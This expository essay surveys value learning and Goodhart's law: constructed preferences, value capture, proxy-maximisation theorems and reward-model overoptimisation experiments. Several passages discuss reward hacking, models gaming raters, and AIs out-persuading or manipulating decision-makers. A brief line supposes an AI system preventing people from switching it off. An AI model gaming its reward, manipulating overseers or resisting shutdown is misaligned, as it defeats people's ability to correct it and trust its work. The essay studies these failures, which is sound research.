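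Work on modelling people's mistakes is encouraging. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a system that infers goals even from actions that fail. It assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Someone who walks up to a locked door without the key probably wants what is behind it, but an observer who expected perfect planning would miss this. The inference depends on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case that walking to the door was a planning error in pursuit of a sensible goal.

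An observer could ask people what they want, but interpreting the answer requires some knowledge of whether it is truthful. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses a puzzle in which an AI asks a guard whether humans prefer cake or death, without knowing whether the guard tells the truth. If the guard says "cake", either the guard is honest and humans prefer cake, or the guard is lying and humans prefer death. The paper points out that the AI has still learned something, since the answer rules out two of the four original possibilities. To work out which humans prefer, it also needs to know something about the guard.

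Suppose two possible worlds generate exactly the same records, but the right action differs between them. A procedure that sees only the records must behave the same way in both. If it picks the right action for the first world with probability 0.7, it can pick the right action for the second with probability at most 0.3. So it succeeds no more than half the time in at least one of the worlds, and a longer record of the same kind would not change that. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this and adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions, or a justified reason to exclude one of the worlds can tell them apart.

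Stuart Armstrong gave an example of two such goals in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". As long as the faces and the words always match, the data can't show which of them matters. Later the AI becomes able to write on the pictures itself. Armstrong thinks its goal has to change along with its understanding of the world, because a goal that keeps its naive definition will go badly wrong once the AI can do new things.

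### Learning what to want by living

People's goals also change as they learn more, and they seem to manage this by trying things. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film service that has to infer the taste of a viewer who is still discovering it. If the viewer's choices improve until the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the service can find the best option simply by assuming that the viewer's latest choice is the favourite. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much such a viewer likes everything else. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may find comedies nearly as good or may hate them. If the viewer instead keeps choosing with some randomness, picking better-liked films more often, the frequencies reveal the strength of each preference.

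In this model, the viewer has a fixed true reward and receives it after every film. The model covers how the viewer learns which films they enjoy, but not how they learn whether enjoyment is what they want from an evening.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that experience could answer that kind of question too. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people should be free to try different "experiments in living", so that practice can show what each way of life is worth. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, interprets "experiment" literally. On her reading, people can test a conception of the good by living according to it and seeing whether they can endorse the result.

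Anderson's main example is Mill's own life. His father had brought him up on the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in quantity. At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression and recovered partly by reading poetry. She argues that the experience exposed a fault in Bentham's theory, which did not distinguish between higher and lower pleasures. Mill came to value dignity, beauty and nobility for themselves and to rank them above other goods.

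Mill's experience is the strongest kind of evidence against the claim that trial and error can't tell us what we want. He tried out a goal, it failed, and he adopted a better one that nobody had given him in advance. His upbringing had also steered him strongly away from the second goal, so his teachers had not arranged the signal he got from his unhappiness.

The planner problem also arises when people experiment on their own lives. Mill's misery might have shown that Bentham's goal was wrong, that Mill was pursuing the right goal badly, or that he was exhausted from overwork. He concluded that the theory was at fault because of how the alternatives struck him when he tried them, and that was a judgement about what was worth caring about. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how first-personal this idea of an experiment is. Mill was both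 the subject and the judge of his experiment, so it is unclear how much the result should settle the question for anyone else.

The American philosopher John Dewey answered the demand for a separate judgement in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He argued that an end is a working hypothesis, which people revise when they see what pursuing it involves, rather than something they choose before looking for means. He borrowed Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with the pigs inside, and who go on burning down houses whenever they want pork. The villagers have a goal and an effective method, but they lack the habit of reconsidering the goal in light of what the method destroys. In Dewey's view, there is no final standard outside this process, and people judge each value by the others they hold at the time, which they may later revise.

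Dewey's account describes well how people learn, and it limits the claim. People can question the score by reflecting on their trials, which trial and error alone doesn't involve. But they can do so only because they bring something besides the score to the trial, just as the villagers need to care about houses. Dewey agrees that people bring something more than the score.

People can learn what they want from experience only if the experience does not change the standards they judge it by, they have other experiences to compare it with, and they can undo their mistakes. Someone who takes a job and hates it usually meets all three conditions. Working there has not changed what they want from a job, they remember their old one, and they can resign.

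Dewey would object to requiring such a judge, because everybody's standards come from somewhere. Mill felt this objection keenly. He feared that forces beyond his control had formed his whole character, according to a passage of his autobiography quoted in an account of his life by Brookings, an American research institute. A weaker requirement is enough. Experience may change the judge, as long as the changes aren't selected because they make the result look good. A music student's taste changes as she practises, and this is no reason to distrust it. There would be a reason if her teacher's job depended on her ratings of him and he taught her to admire whatever he could already play.

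### Where the conditions fail

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the early 1970s that people can lack a stable preference to discover. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. When asked to choose, many people took the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often put a higher price on the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same with their own money. An observer would therefore infer opposite preferences from people's choices and their prices. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the method of asking affects what they construct.

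Judgements about rationality can be unstable as well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a betting puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In another study, the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values. Letting the man say which of his actions were mistakes therefore does not solve the cake problem.

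Asking someone to choose between two options can hide the fact that they have no preference. One story may be funnier than another but less moving. A rater who cares about both qualities may be unable to say which story is better overall, but must still pick one if the form offers only two buttons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how such forced choices make incomparable options look comparable. The rater has to weigh humour against feeling, but the answer doesn't record that weighting, which may differ next time. Research on choice suggests that people often discard the clearly worse options first and then pick among the rest by some secondary rule, sometimes partly at random. A reward model trained on forced choices will learn a ranking that the rater does not hold. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites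 both the construction of preferences and the conflict between values as reasons to doubt that preferences adequately represent human values.

These findings do not extend to every preference. No order of questions makes people indifferent to being burned, and most shoppers know that they prefer fresh milk to sour. Preferences seem most open to influence when a choice is unfamiliar or involves values that are hard to compare, as in Bob's choice between societies.

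In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and that having one may also change what they care about most. Asking parents doesn't solve the problem. If nearly all parents are glad they had children and nearly all childless people are glad they didn't, each group is judging by standards that its own life helped form, and someone still deciding has to choose whose standards to use. They also can't try parenthood and then undo it. Paul suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. That means deciding which kind of life to value before experiencing parenthood.

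The measure itself can also change the judge. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person begins with rich and rather vague values, enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and then pursues that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to be healthier and ends up walking on an injured foot to reach the daily total. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes the same thing in firms, where managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal. Management researchers call this surrogation.

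Value capture is worse than an ordinary bad proxy because the person who would have objected to the proxy now accepts it as the goal. The insurance clerks who overpaid claims still knew that those payments were not accurate. A captured manager sees the numbers rise and feels that things are going well, because he has come to judge success by those numbers. The same may happen to a user whose judgement shifts over months of conversation with a chatbot. To the person affected, capture can feel like Mill's discovery of poetry, as if he has finally understood what matters. An outsider can look at whether the source of the change benefits from it. Poetry gained nothing from Mill's approval, whereas a fitness company sells more step counters when people care about steps.

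Groups face a further difficulty, even if every member knows exactly what they want. Suppose a town council can build a playground, a library or a clinic, and its three members rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Playground | Library | Clinic |
| Member 2 | Library | Clinic | Playground |
| Member 3 | Clinic | Playground | Library |

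Two of the three prefer the playground to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the playground. If the council works by trial and error, always moving to whatever a majority prefers to the present plan, it will cycle through the three options forever. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The council gets accurate, immediate feedback at every step, but there is no majority goal for it to reach.

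Manheim gives a committee as an example of an incoherent goal, then discusses schools. People want education to produce satisfied adults, capable workers, curious minds and informed citizens. These aims can conflict, and the results take decades to appear, so schools use grades and graduation rates, which track the aims poorly. He recommends structured discussion and a compromise that everyone finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's favourite. He prefers this to a measure built on incompatible goals, which he thinks is often worse than doing nothing. But a compromise depends on the members' agreement, and no amount of data about their wishes would have determined it.

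### Choosing a way to reflect

Since people's present choices are an unreliable guide to what they want, some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed specifying how people should think about their goals and accepting whatever they conclude. The best-known procedure in philosophy is *reflective equilibrium*, a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until all of them fit together. For example, someone who believes that promises always bind, but also that one may break a lunch date to save a drowning child, will probably amend the principle.

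In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious approach called *coherent extrapolated volition*. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they diverge. The idea is attractive in cases like the cake eater's because the AI could work out what he would say if he fully understood both his evening and morning selves, without having to decide which of them was right.

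There are many ways to make him understand, however. He could learn about heart disease first, or about the misery of lifelong dieting. He could think alone or argue with friends, for a week or for a century. The choice between these routes matters if they lead to different answers, and the evidence on question order suggests that some would. Wei Dai, whose example of the manipulator and the defender appeared in Christiano's essay, has questioned why we should expect human values to cohere at all. Armstrong and Mindermann call reflective equilibrium and similar proposals underdefined, and add that a person's assessment of their own rationality can depend on their past and on how someone phrases the question.

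Choosing between procedures for reflection leads to the same regress as the hotel directors' choice between consultants. If people keep the procedure whose conclusions they like best, they are relying on the preferences that reflection was meant to improve. They could instead keep the procedure whose past participants endorse it most warmly, but a cult would also do well by that test.

Moving the question to procedures helps somewhat. People who disagree about abortion or taxes may still agree that a fair discussion excludes lies, threats and drugs, just as jurors can accept the rules of a trial before they know its result. Such agreement rules out the worst procedures but leaves others, and if those lead to different societies, somebody still has to choose among them on other grounds.

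In 2019 Dai made a broader argument, which he called the argument from philosophical difficulty. He argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions very hard. He listed several ways in which things might still go well. People might solve the problems beforehand and build in the answers, or come to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it. An AI might learn to reason philosophically from people. Humanity might stop after building advanced AI and reflect for a very long time before doing anything irreversible. Or AIs might serve and protect their users, and enough of those users might care about philosophy to reach the right answers eventually.

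The lack of a signal matters most in learning from people, even though this approach looks easiest because AI developers already use it. Nobody has a way to check a theory of what is good step by step, as mathematicians can check a proof. Training would therefore have to reward arguments that philosophers accept, and a system might earn more reward by becoming more persuasive.

The main reply is that an AI doesn't have to answer these questions. Christiano has argued that it is enough to build systems that keep people informed, in control and able to correct the systems, so that people can work out the rest in their own time. One reader of Christiano's essay on goal inference suggested that when a preference is unclear, an AI should protect the person's ability to choose, even if that means satisfying their other wishes less fully. Under this rule, the cake eater would keep both the cake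 and the lock. This approach fits the conditions for learning from experience better than any attempt to compute the answer, because it keeps mistakes reversible.

Dai worries that even a well-intentioned AI could put the people making the decisions in situations where their judgement is unreliable, or offer them arguments they have no defence against. Other AIs might do so on purpose. Waiting also puts people at a disadvantage when their rivals do not wait. His critics can answer that most moral views share the urgent priorities, such as avoiding war and extinction, so people could act on those and leave the rest open. This is true of many near-term decisions, but the views differ on what to build once survival is secure. A strict follower of Bentham would consider a future full of simple pleasures ideal, while the older Mill would consider it a great waste.

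## Mathematical models of maximising a proxy

Someone who knows exactly what they want may still have to use a proxy, because they can't measure the goal or can't specify it for a machine. Several mathematical models describe this situation. They assume that every state of the world has a true value, and show how that value changes as a person or machine increases the proxy. The models are therefore relevant to the claim that trial and error improves the proxy and not the goal, but they don't cover how anyone could discover the goal. Depending on how the proxy differs from the goal, the true value can rise steadily or fall disastrously.

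### A limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of features, each with a numerical value. More of any feature is better, but limited resources make it impossible to maximise them all at once. A designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

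Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. As the machine maximises the proxy, the total value of all four features rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two features make up the proxy.

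Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose the machine has finished but some diversity remains. Cutting diversity slightly would free some of the users' attention, which the machine could use to earn a little more revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the machine could not have finished. The machine cuts diversity only because diversity uses resources that could raise the proxy.

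The proof assumes that every feature competes with the proxy for resources, but in practice improving an unmeasured feature sometimes improves the proxy too. A restaurant owner who cares only about revenue may still keep the kitchen clean, because customers who fall ill don't come back. The theorem doesn't cover that case, though the owner has no similar reason to treat the dishwashing staff well.

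Neth reduces the model to two features, happiness x and beauty y, with a true value of x + y. The limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either feature costs twice as much as the one before, and neither can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units available. If y stays as high as the limit allows while x rises, the path looks like this:

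| | x (the proxy) | y | Resources used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| | 3.5 | 3.12 | 20 | 6.62 |
| | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Proxy's maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The proxy, x, keeps rising past that point, so anyone who watches only x sees steady progress. Most of the damage comes at the end, when the last quarter unit of x uses up two units of y.

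Now suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a true value of 4. Maximising x leads to the same corner, worth 4.25. The proxy is as crude as before, but the result is now a small improvement because the starting value was lower.

### When the proxy's maximum is worse than the start

Driving the unmeasured features to their minimum is harmful only if they matter enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to capture this with a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that a big enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. They prove that when the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, as long as some unmeasured feature can fall far enough.

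Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because real features may not be able to fall far enough for the machine to do harm. Starting from (2, 2), the machine did no harm because y could not go below zero. If y could fall to −1, the machine would push x to about 4.29 and the total would end at 3.29, below the starting total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

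The condition is too strong because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. In the same example, we can convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 that keeps every state in the same order. The machine still goes to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3). But now even the worst state has a value above zero, so compactness fails.

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in the best possible states, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. It holds in the example, where the best state has plenty of beauty. Combined with the theorem, it implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. But maximising the proxy can still improve on the present outcome, as the start from (2, 2) shows.

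*Actual Balance* requires that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. It holds if the present state is (3, 3), because a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, but fails if the present state is (2, 2). Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first its research may improve. Later its members publish many variations on the same paper, and no number of papers can make up for having none that matter.

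Actual Balance only requires some ordering of states from worse to better. The ordering can leave some pairs of states unranked, so the condition can apply even to people who cannot compare every pair of options.

It also comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. The theorem establishes that beauty will fall to zero, and Actual Balance adds that a world without beauty is worse than the present one. Whether that is true of a particular proxy depends on a judgement about what matters, which we can't derive from the mathematics. The judgement is easy in the department's case. It may be the opposite for a relief agency in a famine that counts only the calories it delivers, since the agency could neglect taste and variety completely and still leave everyone much better off.

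Neth also compares the harm with what it would take to avoid it. Maximising x in the example gives about 2.4 less value than the best possible state, so finding out the true value and maximising it is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less than that. Compared with the start at (3, 3), the loss is about 1.75.

These theorems all describe where maximisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. Real organisations usually stop long before they reach an extreme, and true value may rise for years before it falls, or fall from the start. Neth acknowledges Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will be dead before proxies fail. He expects proxies to fail sooner with AI, because developers train it with large and growing amounts of optimisation.

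### Noise in the score

A proxy can also measure the right thing inaccurately. Let V be the true value of a variant, such as one of many stories written by a model, and let its score M be V plus a random error. Suppose that V and the error are independent, both average zero, and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected true value of a variant with score m is then

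E[V | M = m] = m · σV² / (σV² + σe²),

where σV and σe are the standard deviations of true value and error, which measure how widely each one varies. If σV = 1 and σe = 2, the fraction is 1/5. A story that scores 5 is expected to be worth 1, and the other 4 points are luck.

In this model, trial and error works, but the value of the chosen story rises more slowly than its score. The highest-scoring of ten stories has an average score of about 3.4 and an average value of about 0.7. With a thousand stories, those averages rise to about 7.2 and 1.4. If every proxy behaved this way, Christiano's worry would be reduced to a warning that high scores overstate value.

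*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best. It suggests that this is the easiest kind of error to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for each score. If all the scores are equally reliable, the top scorer is still the best choice after the discount, but if some are more reliable than others, the choice can change. For example, if a second story scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, its expected value is 1.5, which makes it a better choice than the story that scored 5.

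### Rare, enormous errors

The reassuring result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extraordinarily rare. Suppose instead that a reward model judges stories perfectly, except that one story in a thousand happens to trigger a fault that adds 20 points. The fault has nothing to do with quality, which again averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. The developers keep only stories above some score, and they can choose how strict to be:

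| Lowest score accepted | Average true quality of accepted stories |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

Stricter selection helps at first. But excellent stories are rarer than faults, so at a cut-off of 4, about 97% of the accepted stories passed because of the fault and are of ordinary quality.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The faulty reward model's error isn't strictly heavy-tailed, since it never exceeds 20, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed error over this range of scores. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to something huge, usually just one of them is huge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this for proxies in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for higher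 and higher scores eventually yields variants that are no better than average. If the error is light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the same selection raises true value without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure determines which form occurs.

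These results matter for RLHF because developers usually try to limit the damage from a faulty reward model by penalising the trained model for drifting from the original. They measure this drift by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous average reward with almost no drift. For example, a model might answer as usual, except that the reward model mistakenly gives ten million points to one answer in 100,000. That adds 100 points to the average reward, though the answers are practically as good as before. Such a rare change adds very little to the penalty. With light-tailed, independent errors, gradually relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

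Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 passages written by a language model, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The highest rewards they found were too small and too improbable to produce the catastrophic result. This evidence is limited because no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible inputs, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

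Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the error may depend on true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, raters judge very good and very bad stories exactly, but make errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a very high score usually belongs to a middling story with a large error in its favour, since such errors are more common than brilliant stories. Selecting for higher scores therefore eventually yields stories of average quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why true quality has fallen in training experiments even though reward models look light-tailed.

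Developers could also cap the reward to limit the effect of any single error. This works when the large rewards are errors. But some of a trading program's very large gains and losses are real, and a cap would remove its incentive to take them into account.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures of this kind by cause. They call the noise model *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, because selecting for a high score always selects for noise too.

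In *extremal* Goodhart, high scores come from conditions in which the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its highest readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. In Neth's example, too, extra happiness went along with extra value only at first. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to anticipate than noise, since the change can be sudden and the earlier data give no sign of it.

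*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. An engineer who uses past wind speeds to plan a large wind farm will overestimate its output if the windmills slow the wind. The heart drugs of the 1980s are another example, since extra heartbeats predicted death but suppressing them with those drugs did not prevent it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a possible example from language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no more informative.

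In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Suppose a manager always hires the applicant with the best test result, and the recruiter who draws up the shortlist wants to place his friends. He picks friends whose results overstate how well they work and strangers whose results understate it. The manager then hires a friend, although nobody has cheated on the test and friends do no better on it in general. Manheim and Garrabrant also tell the possibly legendary story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

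The remedies differ by type. Collecting more ratings per story reduces noise, but would not have helped the manager. An experiment can reveal a causal mistake, as the trial of the heart drugs did. If someone is gaming a measure and it is replaced, they will adjust to the new one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its experiments probably leave out the adversarial type, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate their scores on purpose.

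### Why weak incentives can be best

Economists studied a similar problem with people before AI researchers did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the unmeasured tasks.

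"Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses teachers as an example. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 to the pupils, an extra hour on curiosity is worth 8, and each hour added to basic skills takes half an hour from curiosity. If the test is perfectly reliable, the best bonus per hour of basic teaching is 10 − 8 × ½ = 6. Now suppose an hour on curiosity is worth 12, and each hour added to basic skills takes a full hour from it. The formula then gives −2, which means the school should fine teachers for good results. Teachers could avoid the fine by letting results slip, so in practice the best bonus may be zero, even with a perfectly reliable test.

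Holmstrom and Milgrom give a sharper result for home renovation. A builder can attend to punctuality, which the owner can measure, or to courtesy and careful work, which the owner can't. Assume the job is worthless without some careful work. A builder on a fixed wage is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the owner can ask for some of each. If the owner pays any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into being punctual, so the fixed wage is best.

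This conclusion holds only if the builder would do some work without a bonus. If he would do none, the owner has to choose between distorted effort and no effort. The model also treats effort on one task as a perfect substitute for effort on another, which makes the builder's response unrealistically extreme. A real builder would probably cut back on careful work without abandoning it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their model in how firms pay people. In the studies they cite, fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. The model explains this difference: a franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to protect it, but a manager with a strong sales bonus might run the restaurant down. The studies only compare existing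 arrangements, so other differences between franchisees and managers could also explain the difference in pay.

An employer can sometimes split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A school, for example, could have different teachers for basic skills and creative thinking. Splitting the work doesn't help when a single act has both a measured and an unmeasured side, such as how persuasive a piece of advice is and whether it is true.

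*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a system that optimises a limited set of measures must under-invest in the kinds of quality those measures omit. The case for weak incentives applies only partly to AI. A language model learns to write passable stories from human text before anyone rates its work, so light training on ratings leaves it with something like the builder's willingness to do careful work on a fixed wage. A system that learned everything from its score would have no such earlier habits to rely on.

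### Changing the proxy and stopping early

If a proxy works for a while and then fails, people could replace it before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work. At regular intervals, the designer compares how much true value each feature would add for the same resources, and puts the most valuable ones into the proxy. In Neth's example, when happiness (x) is 4 and beauty (y) is 2, a little extra spending buys four times as much beauty as happiness. The designer therefore changes the proxy from x to y, and true value rises until x and y both reach about 3.32. The designer must then intervene again, or the machine will keep increasing beauty until no happiness is left.

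The machine must also change the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up, and must not waste resources. A wasteful machine might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the safest policy against the worst wasteful machine is to switch it off at once.

In another version of the model, the machine leaves the unmeasured features exactly as they are. With y fixed at 3, x can rise to about 3.58, and every increase in the proxy also increases true value. The two methods can be combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least valuable features and the machine keeps the others fixed. This combination leads to the best possible state.

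Neth objects that these methods need the information people lacked when they chose to use a proxy. The designer has to measure beauty, and know what a little more of it is worth compared with happiness, to change the proxy at the right moment. Somebody also has to notice when beauty changes in order to keep it fixed. Using several proxies makes it harder for a machine to do well on all of them while failing at the goal, but they can still all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

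Neth describes a strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have and stop when things start to get worse. This requires them to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, not what it is. In his example, they would stop shortly after x passes 3.32, with almost all the possible benefit. If they learn of the decline only when x has reached 4, they have lost the whole gain, and if they learn of it slightly later, they have already suffered a serious loss.

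*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for when to stop maximising the proxy that doesn't require measuring true value. The rule treats the proxy and the true reward as directions and assumes a known limit on the angle between them. In Neth's example, the proxy points along x, and true value points diagonally, 45 degrees away. Any step within 45 degrees of the x direction is safe, while a larger turn may reduce true value. Once the machine has reached the resource limit, its path bends past 45 degrees at x = 3.32, which is where true value peaks. But the rule works only if the limit on the angle is correct, and setting it requires knowing a good deal about the true reward. A cautious guess at the limit can also stop the process while true value is still rising.

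With the faulty reward model, average scores rise with every stricter cut-off, including those that make the stories worse, so the scores are little help in deciding when to stop tightening it. Someone has to read the accepted stories and recognise that the highest-scoring ones are ordinary. That is easy enough for stories, but for claims that readers can't check, the developers would need some other evidence to decide when to stop.

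Delay and outside events make it even harder to judge the direction. If a drought reduces a country's welfare, the government could wrongly blame a policy target and abandon it even though it was helping. Neth adds that people who do notice a problem may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on, and that an AI system may prevent them from switching it off.

His strategy relies on people having an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Value capture can distort that sense, and people affected by it may see no reason to stop.

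## Training experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can't determine by mathematics alone whether optimising a real reward model will help or do harm, but they can test it on a task whose answers they already know. They hide the answer key, train a model on a proxy such as people's ratings, and then mark the model's work against the key. If ratings and marks rise together, the proxy has worked. If the ratings rise but the marks don't change, the model has learned to get better ratings without improving at the task.

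Researchers could train a model on Bob's opinion of its advice, but they couldn't complete the experiment because they have no answer key to check the advice against. They therefore study tasks that have one, such as reading questions and programming exercises. Applying the results to Bob means assuming that people misjudge work that can't be checked at least as badly as work that can. This is plausible, since a rater who can't look anything up has less evidence, but the experiments don't test it. They also don't examine how people decide what they want, because the researchers decide that when they choose the answer key.

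### A model in place of the raters

Plotting a smooth curve takes many human ratings, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, whose score the experiment treated as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

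They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a request and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. With both methods the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

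Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which developers penalise in RLHF. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast that improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method, and researchers have to estimate them from the results.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, where the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape. The gold score is measured in standard deviations above the original model's average.

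| Answers written (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 lowers the gold score only slightly, because d grows very slowly with the number of answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. At a distance of about 12, the model is no better than it was before training, and beyond that it is worse.

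Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because it can't hold at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made its answers better from the start, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the proxy overstated quality by about the same amount. This is some evidence against the fear that more capable systems exploit a proxy more, but it comes from only two model sizes.

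The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxy's errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

The gold score counted as the truth only because the researchers chose to treat it that way. Raters sometimes prefer work that only looks right, as when people training a robot hand rewarded it for appearing to grasp a ball. A gold model that learned from ratings can inherit such mistakes. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues say that it does not measure the gap between ratings and what the raters wanted.

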